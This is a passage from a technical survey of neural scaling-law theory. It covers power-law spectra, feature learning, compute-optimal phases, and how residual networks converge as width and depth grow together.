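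In their simulation a was 1.25 and b was 1.5, so the exponent was 1 early in training and 0.5 late. Feature k takes a time of order k^a to learn, so a network of width n should change exponents at a time of order n^a. Ignoring constants, that is about 300 steps for a width of 100 and 100,000 steps for a width of 10,000. This agrees with the experiments of Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, in which the narrowest networks were the first to fall behind. The model also explains why an average of many narrow networks did worse than one wide network, since averaging removes the random errors in the kernel but doesn't supply the directions that narrow networks lack.

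The 1/n law and the fractional law can therefore both hold for the same network. We get 1/n if we fix the training time and let the width grow, and n^(-(b−1)) if we train each network until it stops improving and then compare widths. A claim about the convergence rate needs to include how long the networks train.

The length of training also affects the data exponent. If the network trains to convergence on D fixed examples, it learns roughly D features, so the data exponent becomes b−1, the same as the size exponent. This case is the wrong comparison for Hoffmann and colleagues' models, which made only one pass over their data, even though equal exponents are closer to the refitted Chinchilla values of 0.35 and 0.37.

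The predicted data exponent also depends on what counts as a feature in a transformer. If the number of usable features n is proportional to the number of parameters N, the one-pass model with b = a predicts a data exponent of 0.26. If n is proportional to width instead, then N is proportional to n² at fixed depth, and a size exponent of 0.35 in N becomes 0.70 in n. This gives a = 1.70 and a data exponent of 0.41. The refitted value of 0.37 lies between the two, so it doesn't rule out the theory until someone establishes which count is right.

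Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, start from the infinitely wide network instead and treat finite width as a weak perturbation. They too assume a power-law spectrum. With enough data, the learning curve approaches that of the infinite network, with a correction for finite width. The result applies only to networks that stay near the kernel limit.

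Bordelon and colleagues tested their theory on residual networks that classified objects in small synthetic photographs as animate or inanimate. They measured the spectrum of the initial kernel, which gave a = 2.0, and the share of the task beyond feature k, which fell as k^(-0.15), so b = 1.15. The predicted exponent for compute is (b−1)/(a+1) = 0.05. Networks with fixed features followed this prediction closely. At that exponent, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. Ordinary networks, which could change their features, improved much faster.

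### Features that change during training

In *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon and colleagues let the random mixtures change as well. When the features are fixed, the exponent for training time is r = (b−1)/a. Feature learning improves this exponent only on the hard tasks described earlier, those with r below 1.

On a hard task, the features grow throughout training, and larger features speed up learning. Suppose that the loss falls as t^(-χ) after t steps. In the model, the kernel then grows as t^(1−χ), which makes t steps as effective as t^(2−χ) steps with fixed features. The loss must therefore fall as t^(-r(2−χ)). For the two expressions to agree, χ has to equal r(2−χ), so

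χ = 2r/(1 + r).

| Exponent with fixed features, r | Exponent with feature learning |
|---|---|
| 0.075 | 0.14 |
| 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 |

The exponent nearly doubles on the hardest tasks.

Bordelon and colleagues tested the formula on four-layer ReLU networks that learned functions on a circle. They varied r between 0.10 and 1.50 by changing how much fine oscillation the functions contained, and the measured exponents agreed well with the formula. The formula also worked for networks trained on a million synthetic handwritten digits, for which r was 0.30. For small synthetic photographs, with r at 0.075, the loss at first followed the predicted exponent of 0.14 but later fell faster, so those networks must have changed their features in ways that the model leaves out.

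In this model, feature learning leaves the exponent for size at b−1 because Bordelon and colleagues restricted the updates so that the features always stay within the span of the original N mixtures. Without the restriction, even a model with a single feature could eventually fit the whole target, and size would not matter. The model therefore can't show whether feature learning improves the size exponent of real networks.

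Feature learning removes the conflict with the refitted Chinchilla exponents. If we treat training steps as proportional to tokens, exponents of 0.35 for size and 0.37 for data correspond to r = 0.23 and a = 1.5. This match isn't evidence for the model, because two adjustable parameters were fitted to two measurements. But the fitted values specify a spectrum that researchers could look for in the initial kernel of a language model.

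### Phases of compute-optimal training

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and longer training. Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, solved this problem for the model with fixed features and one-pass training. They found two more terms in the loss besides those for size and time. The first, (1/N) × t^(-(1−1/a)), arises because random mixing spreads part of the leading features over many directions, where the model learns them slowly. The second, t^(-(2−1/a)), is the noise from training on small random batches.

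The best model size makes the two dominant terms equal. Which two dominate depends on a and b, so the possible tasks fall into phases. The table gives the three phases with a above 1.

| Task | Terms that balance | Best model size | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| b < a+1 | Time and size | C^(1/(a+1)) | C^(-(b−1)/(a+1)) |
| a+1 < b < 2a | Time and spread-out features | C^((b−a)/b) | C^(-(b−1)/b) |
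| b > 2a | Batch noise and spread-out features | C^(1/2) | C^(-(1−1/(2a))) |

The fourth phase and two other subphases occur where a is below 1. In several regions, the best model size grows as C^(1/2) regardless of a and b. Paquette and colleagues suggest that this may be a universal rule that explains the Chinchilla result.

The loss exponent makes this explanation less convincing. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, the loss above the floor falls as about C^(-0.18) with the best division of compute. The phase with b > 2a gives the right division, but its loss exponent is always above 0.5. A subphase with a < 1 gives an optimal model size that grows as C^(1/2) and a loss exponent of (b−1)/2, so b = 1.36 would match both measurements. But when a is below 1, the total variance grows without bound as we add features. Paquette and colleagues therefore let the number of features in the data grow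 in proportion to model size, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed distribution of text.

Exponents in these phases can also settle slowly. The measured exponents were still changing in simulations that ran for a full day on one A100 graphics processor. A model size of about 1,000 is usually enough to get an exponent to within 0.05. Near the boundary between two phases, however, the exponent can keep drifting up to extremely large sizes, and a real model could be near such a boundary without anyone knowing.

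### Width, depth and context as separate terms

All the models so far have a single measure of size. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) analyses a simplified transformer in which width and depth have different roles. Each prompt contains P solved examples of a new linear regression problem, and the transformer has to answer further questions about that problem without changing its parameters. Its attention is linear, without the usual softmax normalisation. Each block can carry out one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt, so the number of blocks, L, is the number of steps.

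Whether depth helps depends on the training problems. If the features have the same covariance in every prompt, training stores the inverse of that covariance in the weights, and one block is enough for long prompts. The resulting model fails when the covariance changes. If the directions of the features rotate randomly from prompt to prompt, no single stored inverse works for all prompts, and the model needs many blocks.

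In the rotating case, suppose that each problem has eigenvalues k^(-ν) and that r again measures difficulty, so that the tail beyond feature k falls as k^(-νr). The loss is then approximately

c_t t^(-r/(2+r)) + c_n n^(-νr) + c_L L^(-r) + c_P P^(-νr),

where t is the number of training steps and the c's are constants. The sum is approximate. The result is that each term gives the correct power when the other three resources are unlimited.

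The width and depth terms both follow from the tail sum. A width of n leaves n features available, so the loss is the tail beyond n. Gradient descent needs about k^ν steps to learn feature k, so L blocks learn the first L^(1/ν) features, and the tail beyond them falls as L^(-r). Width and depth are in balance when both allow the same number of features, which gives the optimal shape

L ∝ n^ν.

With ν = 1.5, doubling the width requires 2.8 times as many blocks. The common practice of keeping the ratio of depth to width fixed would be optimal only for ν = 1.

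If this carries over to real transformers, the exponent fitted to N depends on how the designers chose the shapes of their models. For example, when ν = 1.5, r = 0.5 and N = n²L, the loss falls as N^(-0.21) with the optimal shape. With a fixed ratio of depth to width, depth eventually becomes the limitation and the loss falls as N^(-0.17), even though the data and the infinite limit are the same.

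The formula above assumes that training adjusts one combined attention matrix. When Bordelon and colleagues instead trained the separate matrices that make up attention in a transformer, the exponent for training time became 5r/(5r+2). For r = 0.5, this raises it from 0.20 to 0.56, while the depth exponent stays the same.

In experiments, depth also helped transformers with softmax attention trained with Adam, but these experiments don't establish the same exponents. The theory covers only linear regression problems and represents width with a random projection that training never changes.

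### The assumption behind the power law

All these models assume a power law in order to derive one, since they start with a power-law spectrum and add up its tail. Lin and colleagues proved that other spectra give other laws. If the variances fall as 1/(k log^a k), the loss above the floor falls only as a power of the logarithm of N. For a = 2, the tail is about 1/ln N, which is 0.22 at N = 100 and 0.11 at N = 10,000, whereas the spectrum k^(-1.5) gives 0.20 and 0.02. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, likewise found no scaling law for data whose features all have the same variance. An infinite limit alone is therefore not enough to produce a power law.

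Defenders of the models reply that real spectra do follow power laws. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan measured one that does in the kernels of their image networks. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) uses truncated power laws to describe activations inside transformer blocks. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) describes power-law spectra as ubiquitous, with examples from natural images and the internal representations of language models. It also shows that a layer of random nonlinear features has a spectrum with the same exponent as its input's, and *Spectral Reach* (2026) shows the same for the kernel of a ReLU network. If the data has a power-law spectrum, the features a network starts with should therefore have one too.

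This reply makes the assumption plausible but doesn't give the right exponent for language. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses word frequencies to estimate that a is about 1.8 to 2.2 for language embeddings. With weights of equal size, the exponent for N would then be between 0.8 and 1.2, far above 0.35. Setting b = 1.35 brings the exponent for N back to 0.35, but for a = 2 the data exponent is then only 0.17, or 0.30 with feature learning.

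Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, measured how strongly different directions in a model's final layer affect its next-token probabilities. In models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the eigenvalues fell roughly as 1/k for ranks k between 2 and 80, which corresponds to a = 1, the borderline case in which the tail sum is infinite. They don't contradict the other estimate, because they describe the model's outputs rather than the covariance of the data. But applying the theory requires the spectrum of one particular kernel, over as many features as the largest model can learn, not just the first 80.

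Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, argue that spectra measured after training also depend on the architecture and the training process, since different architectures trained on the same data have different power laws. They note that measurements sometimes cannot distinguish a power law from other distributions, such as the log-normal. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) starts from measured correlations between tokens instead of network spectra.

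### When the spectrum ends

A data source's spectrum may contain only finitely many eigenvalues. In the model of Maloney and colleagues, the data come from a hidden space with a finite number of dimensions, and the loss follows a power law only while N and D are both much smaller than that number. Once either exceeds it, the loss plateaus as that quantity grows. They point out that nobody has seen this plateau in language models and that the number of hidden dimensions in natural data is unknown. If the model applied to Chinchilla, the number would have to be far larger than its 1.4 trillion training tokens.

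Such a number is compatible with the estimates of 13 to 90 for the dimension of the manifold on which language-model representations lie, because the two numbers measure different things. A circle has one dimension, but a function on it can contain infinitely many frequencies, and in the regression model each frequency is a separate feature. The number of input variables doesn't determine where the spectrum ends either. Maloney and colleagues found that nonlinear features can extend the power law, and they regard this as essential to what neural networks do.

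Suppose the variances are k^(-1.5) but stop at k = 10,000. With unlimited data, the error above the floor is the sum of the variances from k = N to 10,000, or about 2N^(-1/2) − 0.02.

| N | Error if the spectrum never ends | Error if it ends at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.200 | 0.180 |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.043 |
| 5,000 | 0.028 | 0.008 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0 |

Up to N = 10,000, the two columns differ by a constant 0.02. A power law with a free floor would therefore fit these models almost perfectly and give the correct exponent of 0.5, but its floor would be 0.02 below the true one. The real loss would stop improving at N = 10,000, while the extrapolated curve would keep falling towards a loss that no model can reach, and the smaller runs would not reveal the difference.

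## What changes when depth also goes to infinity

The 1/n correction applies to networks that widen at a fixed depth. Larger language models usually have more layers too, and each layer of a plain network adds random error to the error it receives. If depth grows in proportion to width, the extra layers add error as fast as the extra width removes it, so the network never approaches its infinite-width limit.

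### The ratio of depth to width

In a linear network with random weights, each layer multiplies a list of n numbers by a matrix whose entries have mean zero and variance 1/n. The signal strength at a layer is the average of the squares of its n numbers. As Li derives, each layer multiplies this strength by the average of the squares of n standard normal variables, a random factor with mean 1 and variance 2/n.

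When factors multiply, their logarithms add. Each logarithm has a mean of about −1/n and a variance of about 2/n, so after L layers the logarithm of the signal strength is roughly normal with mean −L/n and variance 2L/n. This approximate distribution depends on width and depth only through the ratio L/n. The table gives the result for an input of strength 1.

| L/n | Layers at width 1,000 | Median strength | Range for two thirds of networks | Average strength |
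|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.86 to 1.14 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.58 to 1.42 | 1 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.09 to 1.51 | 1 |

At a ratio of 0.01, the infinite-width prediction of exactly 1 is a fair approximation. At a ratio of 1, about a quarter of all pairs of networks that differ only in their random weights have signal strengths more than a factor of ten apart. The average strength stays at 1 because a few networks with very strong signals offset the roughly three quarters with a strength below 1.

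*Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (Hanin and Nica, 2018) proved that this log-normal distribution holds for many kinds of random weights. For ReLU networks, the variance is 5L/n instead of 2L/n. If the layers have different widths, the sum of 1/n over all layers replaces L/n, so one layer of width 10 adds as much randomness as 100 layers of width 1,000. Similar products determine the size of the gradients used in training. *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (Hanin, 2022) proved for a simplified version of the problem that gradients explode or vanish if and only if L/n is large.

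The order in which width and depth go to infinity therefore matters, as Hanin and Nica point out. If width goes first, every factor becomes 1 and the signal keeps its strength through any number of layers. If depth goes first, the logarithm goes to minus infinity and the signal shrinks to zero in almost every network. If both grow with L/n fixed, the strength stays random however large the network becomes.

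Depth also spoils the expansion in powers of 1/n. Hanin found that the terms of order 1/n^k often grow like L^k. In the linear network, for example, the average of the squared signal strength is

(1 + 2/n)^L ≈ 1 + 2(L/n) + 2(L/n)² + (4/3)(L/n)³ + …

At L/n = 0.01, the first correction is 0.02 and the second is 0.0002, so the first is enough. At L/n = 1, both are 2, and the corrections of all orders add up to 6.4. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) likewise describes perturbation theory as breaking down when the depth-to-width ratio is large.

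The earlier estimate, that a gap of c/n scales as N^(−1/3) when depth grows in proportion to width, assumed that c doesn't depend on depth. But in a plain network c grows in proportion to the depth L, so c/n stays constant and the gap doesn't close.

Residual connections alone don't solve the problem. Li, Nica and Roy (2021), in *The Future is Log-Gaussian*, studied ReLU residual networks in which the strength of each block's update doesn't depend on depth. When the running state and the update have equal weight, the main part of the variance is 2.25L/n, less than half that of a plain ReLU network, but correlations between layers add further variance. In simulations at width 100, the infinite-width prediction was already clearly wrong at L/n = 0.1, while the log-normal prediction fitted well. Their proof depends on a conjecture about the signal's direction, which their simulations support.

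A transformer with 48 blocks and a width of 1,600 has a depth-to-width ratio of 0.03. In a plain linear network of that shape, signal strength would typically vary by about 25 per cent between initialisations.

The depth at which infinite-width theory fails also depends on the architecture. *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (Seleznova, 2026) analyses linear recurrent networks, which apply the same random matrix at every step, so errors reinforce each other. For a network of width n, the theory fails after about √n steps instead of n. At a width of 10,000, the paper's formula gives an average signal strength of 1.04 after 100 steps and about 10 after 300, whereas independent layers would keep the average at 1.

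### Keeping the ratio fixed

One advantage of a large L/n is that it can restore feature learning. Under the scaling that leads to the kernel limit, each layer's features barely change, but the small changes add up over many layers. *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies* (Yaida, 2022) found that the total effect is proportional to L/n^(1−s), where s runs from 0 for the kernel scaling to 1 for the maximal-update scaling. For the kernel scaling, this is L/n, so features stay fixed in the limit only if width grows faster than depth.

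Li, working with Boris Hanin and Lorenzo Noci, studies the proportional limit, in which the ratio of depth to width, L/n, approaches a positive constant. To keep such networks stable, the activation functions must become closer to linear as the network grows, for example with slopes that differ from 1 by about 1/√n, and the learning rate must fall as 1/L. Li's equations cover one training step, and Li expects them to extend to any finite number of steps.

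The signal strength in an infinite network of this kind is still random, and its distribution depends on the depth-to-width ratio, L/n. Two families of models with different ratios would approach different limits, possibly with different losses. A scaling law fitted to models with a mix of ratios would then combine data from models approaching different limits.

### Shrinking each block's update

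The alternative is to weaken each block's update as the number of blocks grows. Suppose each block of a linear residual network adds its output, multiplied by 1/√L, to the running state. The block then multiplies the signal strength by a random factor with mean 1 + 1/L and variance of about 4/(nL). Over L blocks, the variances add up to about 4/n, whatever the depth. With 1,000 blocks of width 1,000, the logarithm of the signal strength has a variance of 0.004, compared with 2 in the plain network, so the strength typically varies by about 6 per cent.

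With a multiplier of 1/L, the random contributions add up to a total of order 1/√L, so they vanish as the depth L goes to infinity. An infinitely deep network with random weights then passes its input through unchanged, and the blocks have an effect only after training.

In the 1/√L limit, depth acts as time in a stochastic differential equation, which describes random diffusion like that of a particle in a liquid. Training adds a steady drift to this diffusion. With a 1/L multiplier, the randomness disappears, leaving an ordinary differential equation. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that multipliers between the two, such as L^(−3/4), also have well-defined limits if the learning rate follows a suitable rule.

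The choice of multiplier also determines how much each block learns. For training to change the final state by an amount of order one, each of the L blocks has to contribute about 1/L, if their changes point in the same direction. With a multiplier of 1/L, each block's own output must change by order one, while with 1/√L it only has to change by about 1/√L, because 1/√L × 1/√L = 1/L.

| | Multiplier 1/√L | Multiplier 1/L |
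|---|---|---|
| Total effect of random initial weights | Order 1 | Order 1/√L |
| Change in each block's own output during training | Order 1/√L | Order 1 |
| Limit as depth grows | Random diffusion with drift | Smooth differential equation |

The small change is harmless when a block has a single layer, because the features are then in the running state, which still changes by order one. In *Tensor Programs VI* (2023), Greg Yang and colleagues identified 1/√L as the unique best rule for such blocks because it maximises both feature learning and feature diversity (how much the features vary from layer to layer). For blocks with several layers, as in transformers, they found fundamental limitations in all the infinite-depth limits they considered.

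Yao, Wu and Gao (2025), in *Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks via Feature Learning Dynamics*, traced the failure to the first layer of a two-layer block. Under 1/√L scaling, the change in this layer's features during training shrinks as 1/√L, so the features barely change in a very deep network. The second layer still changes the running state. To correct for the shrinkage, they multiplied the first layer's learning rate by √L. In residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, this lowered the loss and made the best learning rate nearly the same at different depths.

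The other solution is to use a multiplier of 1/L. Dey and colleagues, in *Don't be lazy* (2025), compared the two rules in transformers with 2 to 128 layers. With 1/L, settings tuned on shallow models worked better on deep ones than with 1/√L, and training used compute more efficiently. They named this rule CompleteP because, of the multipliers they considered, only 1/L keeps every layer learning features as width and depth grow. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) reports the same contrast in GPT-2-style transformers, where the best learning rate shifted with depth under 1/√L but not under 1/L.

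*On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (Wong, 2026) justifies the 1/L rule without taking depth to infinity. If width is fixed and the parameters are bounded, then under the rule, the bounds on how fast the loss and its gradient can change do not depend on depth. In experiments with two recent optimisers, Muon and MOGA, the same learning rate was best for GPT-2 models with 2 to 128 layers.

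Some evidence doesn't favour 1/L. Bordelon, Noci and colleagues, in *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks* (2023), found that learning rates also transferred well across depths in image transformers that used 1/√L. In *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm* (2025), the best learning rate for one norm-based optimiser hardly depended on the multiplier. A learning rate that is stable across depths is therefore weak evidence about which limit a network approaches. It suggests that training runs at different depths resemble each other, but doesn't measure how fast the loss approaches a limit.

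### When the two limits commute

The limits of width n and depth L commute if the result is the same whether n goes to infinity first, L does, or both grow together at any relative rate. Hayou and Yang (2023) proved in *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks* that they commute for untrained ReLU residual networks with one-layer blocks and the 1/√L multiplier. The distribution of each neuron approaches a normal curve, with an error of at most a constant times n^(−1/2) + L^(−1/2).

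Depth has a much smaller effect than this bound suggests. In a very wide network with L blocks and an input of strength 1, the variance of a neuron in the last layer is (1 + 1/(2L))^L. This is 1.611 for 5 blocks, 1.645 for 50 and 1.649 in the limit, so the difference from the limit shrinks roughly as 1/L. Width also mattered more than depth in Hayou and Yang's simulations.

Training makes the problem harder because each gradient step changes a block's weights by an amount that depends on the signals from all the other blocks, so the blocks are no longer independent. Zhang and Hayou (2026) handled this dependence for networks without activation functions, again with 1/√L scaling, in *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks*.

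Whether a network approaches its limit as width and depth grow depends on how one measures the error. After any fixed number of ordinary gradient steps, a large network is very likely to be close to the limit, regardless of the order in which width and depth grow or their relative rates. But after just the first step, the average squared output goes to infinity as depth grows at any fixed width.

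Rare initialisations cause this divergence. If the weights reinforce each other in every block, the signal and the gradient both grow exponentially with depth, and the first step then changes every block enormously. In Zhang and Hayou's proof, the probability of one such event falls roughly as e^(−L²/(8n)) for wide networks, while the squared output it produces grows roughly as e^(L²/n). The squared output grows faster than the probability falls, so these extremely rare networks dominate the average.

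Gradient clipping, a common technique that limits the size of each update, removes the problem. Zhang and Hayou proved that, with clipping, the root-mean-square error of the output is at most C × (n^(−1/2) + L^(−1/2)) after any fixed number of steps. The constant C may depend on the number of steps but not on the width n or the depth L. The width rate can't be improved, because random weights already produce an error of that order before training.

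To measure the rates, they trained networks for 15 steps on 128 artificial examples. They varied the width with depth fixed at 12,288, then the depth with width fixed at 12,288. They approximated the unknown limit by the average output of 25 large networks of five shapes. The error fell roughly as n^(−1/2) with width and, after the first few training steps, roughly as L^(−1) with depth. As depth increased, the error soon levelled off because the error from finite width remained, so the estimate of the depth exponent comes from the shallower networks.

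Outputs for the five shapes also converged in a particle-physics classification task. The same happened with five nonlinear activation functions, although those networks were smaller, with dimension at most 256, and the proof doesn't cover them. Zhang and Hayou credit Chaintron, Chizat and Maass with proving that the limits commute during training when the multiplier is 1/L.

These are errors in the output, not the loss. By the earlier argument for smooth losses, the width error raises the average loss by about 1/n, and the depth error changes it by at most about 1/L. If depth grows in proportion to width, both effects shrink as N^(−1/3), so weakening the updates can restore the exponent that a plain network loses. The earlier objection about fixed training data still applies. Also, 15 steps are far fewer than any language model needs.

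### Feature learning at infinite depth

Yao and colleagues went beyond linear networks and described feature learning in the limit. Their main theorem covers one-layer blocks of the form

new state = old state + √(T/(Ln)) × W φ(old state),

where W is a matrix of random weights with variance 1, φ is the activation function and T is a constant that sets the total strength of the blocks. Applying φ before the weights is important. If each block applies φ after the weights instead, and then adds the result to the old state, the state can diverge with depth for ReLU, even with the 1/√L factor.

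They proved that, before training, the squared error of each neuron's value, averaged over initialisations, is at most of order 1/L + 1/n. The same bound holds for the gradients, and the width and depth limits commute. An error of order L^(−1/2) per neuron is compatible with the L^(−1) that Zhang and Hayou measured, because the output averages over all neurons and much of the random error probably cancels.

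Yao and colleagues proved that the output converges to a definite limit after any fixed number of single-example training steps. The proof takes width to infinity first and depth second, and it gives no convergence rate. It also assumes that the limiting equations have a well-behaved solution, which they checked numerically. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with widths n of 32 to 1,024 and depths L of 4 to 128, the error still fell roughly as 1/L + 1/n after 30 passes through the data.

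The limit is simpler than a finite network in that the correlation between the forward and backward passes vanishes. This correlation develops during training because backpropagation computes the gradients with the same weights that produced the output. Each of the L blocks adds a term of order 1/L², so the total is only of order 1/L. Replacing the weights in the backward pass with an independent random copy would therefore give the same trained network in the limit. In experiments at width 128, networks trained these two ways became more alike as depth grew.

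Yao and colleagues presented their limit as an explanation of when scaling trends continue and why returns diminish. They argued that extra width or depth only brings the network closer to the limit, so the benefit shrinks once the network is close. The benefit shrinks this way in every convergent sequence, whether the gap to the limit falls as 1/ln n or e^(−n), so the argument doesn't explain a power law. The theorem supports the existence of a limit during training but doesn't establish how fast networks approach it, and it doesn't cover the multi-layer blocks of transformers.

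The ceiling they describe restricts what a network learns from particular data in a given number of steps more than what it could represent. They also proved that, before training, the infinite network's kernel is rich enough to approximate any continuous function on a sphere.

They suggest raising the ceiling by increasing T, which enlarges the set of functions that the kernel can represent with weights of a given size. In networks with 5 blocks, a moderate value such as 2 improved performance, while a value of 32 made training unstable. Since T changes the limit without changing the number of parameters N, two families of models with the same parameter counts can approach different losses.

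## How fast networks approach the joint limit of width and depth

Scaling down each block's update gives residual networks a limit as they grow wider and deeper together. In 2025 and 2026, mathematicians derived bounds on how fast trained networks approach this limit when each block has two layers, as in a transformer, and its update is multiplied by 1/L, where L is the number of blocks. The bounds depend on the network's shape, so they also imply a best shape for a given number of parameters.

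### Pooling neurons across layers

The networks in these papers update a running state h, a list of n numbers, by

new h = old h + (1/(Lm)) × the sum over m neurons of v φ(u·h/n).

Each neuron has its own n input weights u and n output weights v, so the L blocks contain 2Lmn parameters. One embedding matrix maps the input to the first state, and another maps the last state to the output. These matrices can be fixed or trained.

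Chizat (2026), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, proved that after any fixed number of gradient steps, the state is very likely to differ from its infinite-depth limit by at most a constant times

1/L + √(n/(Lm)).

The difference is the root-mean-square error over the n numbers in the state. In the limit, the state follows a differential equation in which its rate of change is the average contribution of an infinite population of neurons. A network with L blocks solves this equation by Euler's method in L steps, which gives the 1/L error.

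The other term, √(n/(Lm)), is a sampling error, because each block contains only m random neurons instead of the whole population. An earlier bound by Ding and colleagues had a sampling error of 1/√m, which vanishes only if m grows without limit. But each block moves the state by only about 1/L. Ten neighbouring blocks in a network of a thousand therefore receive almost the same state, and their 10m neurons act as one larger sample. Over the whole network the sample size is Lm, which Chizat calls the effective width. The factor √n appears because the numbers in v have a typical initial size of √n, the largest at which training still changes each neuron's response by an amount of order one. Averaging Lm of them leaves an error of √n/√(Lm) in each coordinate.

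Even networks with one neuron per block approach the limit if they have enough blocks. Chizat trained networks for 100 steps on 10 random examples with n = 10, by which time the loss was close to zero, and the errors followed 0.15/L + 0.22/√(Lm). The second term is the sampling error, which is 0.0022 for both 100 blocks of 100 neurons and 10,000 blocks of one neuron. Chizat compares the trade-off to training on random batches, with 1/L as the learning rate and m as the batch size. For a fixed Lm, a larger m doesn't reduce the sampling error, but it lets more of the computation run in parallel.

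The main difficulty in the proof is that neurons do not stay independent during training, because each neuron's updates depend on all the others. Chizat pairs every neuron with an independent copy that starts from the same weights and trains inside the infinite network. An induction over training steps then shows that the real neurons stay close to their copies.

The bound matched the errors well in another 2,100 networks of different shapes, as long as n/(Lm) was not too large. These networks had up to 200 blocks, up to 200 neurons per block and n up to 100. At larger values of n/(Lm), errors can compound from block to block and become very large. Chizat believes such explosions, though rare, rule out any bound on the average error unless training clips the gradients more strongly. Zhang and Hayou found the same kind of divergence in linear networks.

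The rate also depends on the scaling rule. If the designer multiplies every block's contribution by an extra factor α that grows with the network, and reduces the learning rates to match, the blocks become linear in their weights and the network approaches a different limit. At fixed n, Chizat's bound is then 1/α + 1/L + α/√(Lm). The best choice of α is (Lm)^(1/4), which leaves an error of (Lm)^(−1/4) in very deep networks. Ignoring constants, that is 0.1 for 10,000 neurons, compared with 0.01 under the original rule.

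### The width of the main stream

Chizat's limit still has a state of n numbers, and it depends on the random embedding matrices. Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, took n to infinity as well. They proved that the error in both the hidden states and the outputs is very likely to be at most a constant times

1/L + √(n/(Lm)) + 1/√n.

The new term arises because a random embedding distorts the geometry of the data. For example, two unrelated inputs should have an inner product of zero, but after embedding in n dimensions it is typically about 1/√n. In the limit, the coordinates of the state behave like independent draws from one distribution, and the output, which averages over them, is no longer random.

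The theorem assumes a smooth activation function, so it covers smooth approximations of ReLU but not ReLU itself. It also requires clipped gradients and a hidden width m that grows at least in proportion to n. Chaintron and colleagues think only n/(Lm) → 0 is necessary, and their experiments gave a different limit when this ratio stayed constant. Widening a network at a fixed depth while keeping m = 4n leaves the ratio unchanged, so the network never reaches the joint limit.

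They tested the rates on networks with 50 blocks and tanh activations, after 15 steps on 10 random examples. The error in the last hidden state closely followed the square root of

0.8² × n/(Lm) + 2.5²/n.

The 1/L term was too small to see. The experiments used a network with n = m = 2,000 in place of the infinite one, and that network's error of about 0.1 inflated the smallest measurements. For linear networks, where the limit could be computed accurately, the same rates held after 5 steps.

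Since n appears in the numerator of one term and the denominator of the other, a wider main stream can make the hidden states less accurate. With 50 blocks of 200 neurons, the fitted error is lowest at n = 312, where it is 0.20. At n = 2,000 it is 0.36, although the network has more than six times as many parameters.

### The best shape for accurate hidden states

Suppose the budget is N parameters, with N proportional to Lmn. Then Lm is proportional to N/n, and the sampling term becomes

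√(n/(Lm)) = √(n²/N) = n/√N.

The best n makes this equal to 1/√n, up to constants:

n^(3/2) = N^(1/2), so n = N^(1/3) and Lm = N^(2/3).

Both terms are then N^(−1/6). The depth must be at least N^(1/6), since otherwise the 1/L term would dominate, and at most N^(1/3), since otherwise m would be smaller than n. Within that range, the bound doesn't favour any particular depth.

With an exponent of 1/6, halving the error takes 64 times as many parameters, and reducing it tenfold takes a million times as many. Experiments by Chaintron and colleagues show that hidden states do converge this slowly.

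### Why outputs converge faster

Users of a network see only its outputs, and these were more accurate than the theorem guarantees. In the same experiments, the output error followed 0.15 × n/(Lm) and 0.9/√n, again combined as the square root of the sum of squares. Chaintron and colleagues therefore conjecture that the true rate for outputs is

1/L + n/(Lm) + 1/√n.

The middle term no longer has a square root. Their explanation is that the output averages over the n coordinates of the state, so independent errors of size √(n/(Lm)) mostly cancel, leaving only 1/√(Lm), which is smaller than 1/√n. But errors from different blocks also interact in pairs, and the product of two errors, which has size n/(Lm), doesn't average to zero.

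The best shape changes accordingly. With Lm proportional to N/n, the middle term is n²/N, and setting it equal to 1/√n gives

n^(5/2) = N, so n = N^(2/5) and Lm = N^(3/5).

The output error is then N^(−1/5) if L is at least N^(1/5). Chaintron and colleagues recommend the smallest depth that meets this condition, because a computer must process the blocks one after another. This gives L = N^(1/5) and m = N^(2/5), so both widths should grow as the square of the depth. Doubling the depth then means quadrupling both widths, which takes 32 times as many parameters and halves the output error.

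Gibson and Reisinger (2026), in *Outputs Converge Faster than Hidden States in Trained Deep ResNets*, proved the upper bound in this conjecture for a fixed embedding dimension n. For Gaussian initial weights, the output error is very likely to be at most a constant times

1/L + 1/√(Lm) + n/(Lm),

apart from a logarithmic factor in the number of steps and the probability of failure. In any single direction fixed in advance, the error of the hidden state is only 1/L + 1/√(Lm), apart from the product term n/(Lm). The larger error in the full state comes from adding up n such directions, whereas the output depends on only a few.

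Proving this for trained networks is harder because each layer's neurons influence the states they learn from. The proof therefore compares the network with copies that each have one layer removed. The states in such a copy are independent of the missing layer's initial weights, so the usual rules for averaging independent quantities apply to that layer.

Their theorem requires a convex loss and measures output error in a way that depends on the loss. For cross-entropy, the distance between two lists of probabilities p and q is

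2 arccos(the sum of √(p_i q_i)).

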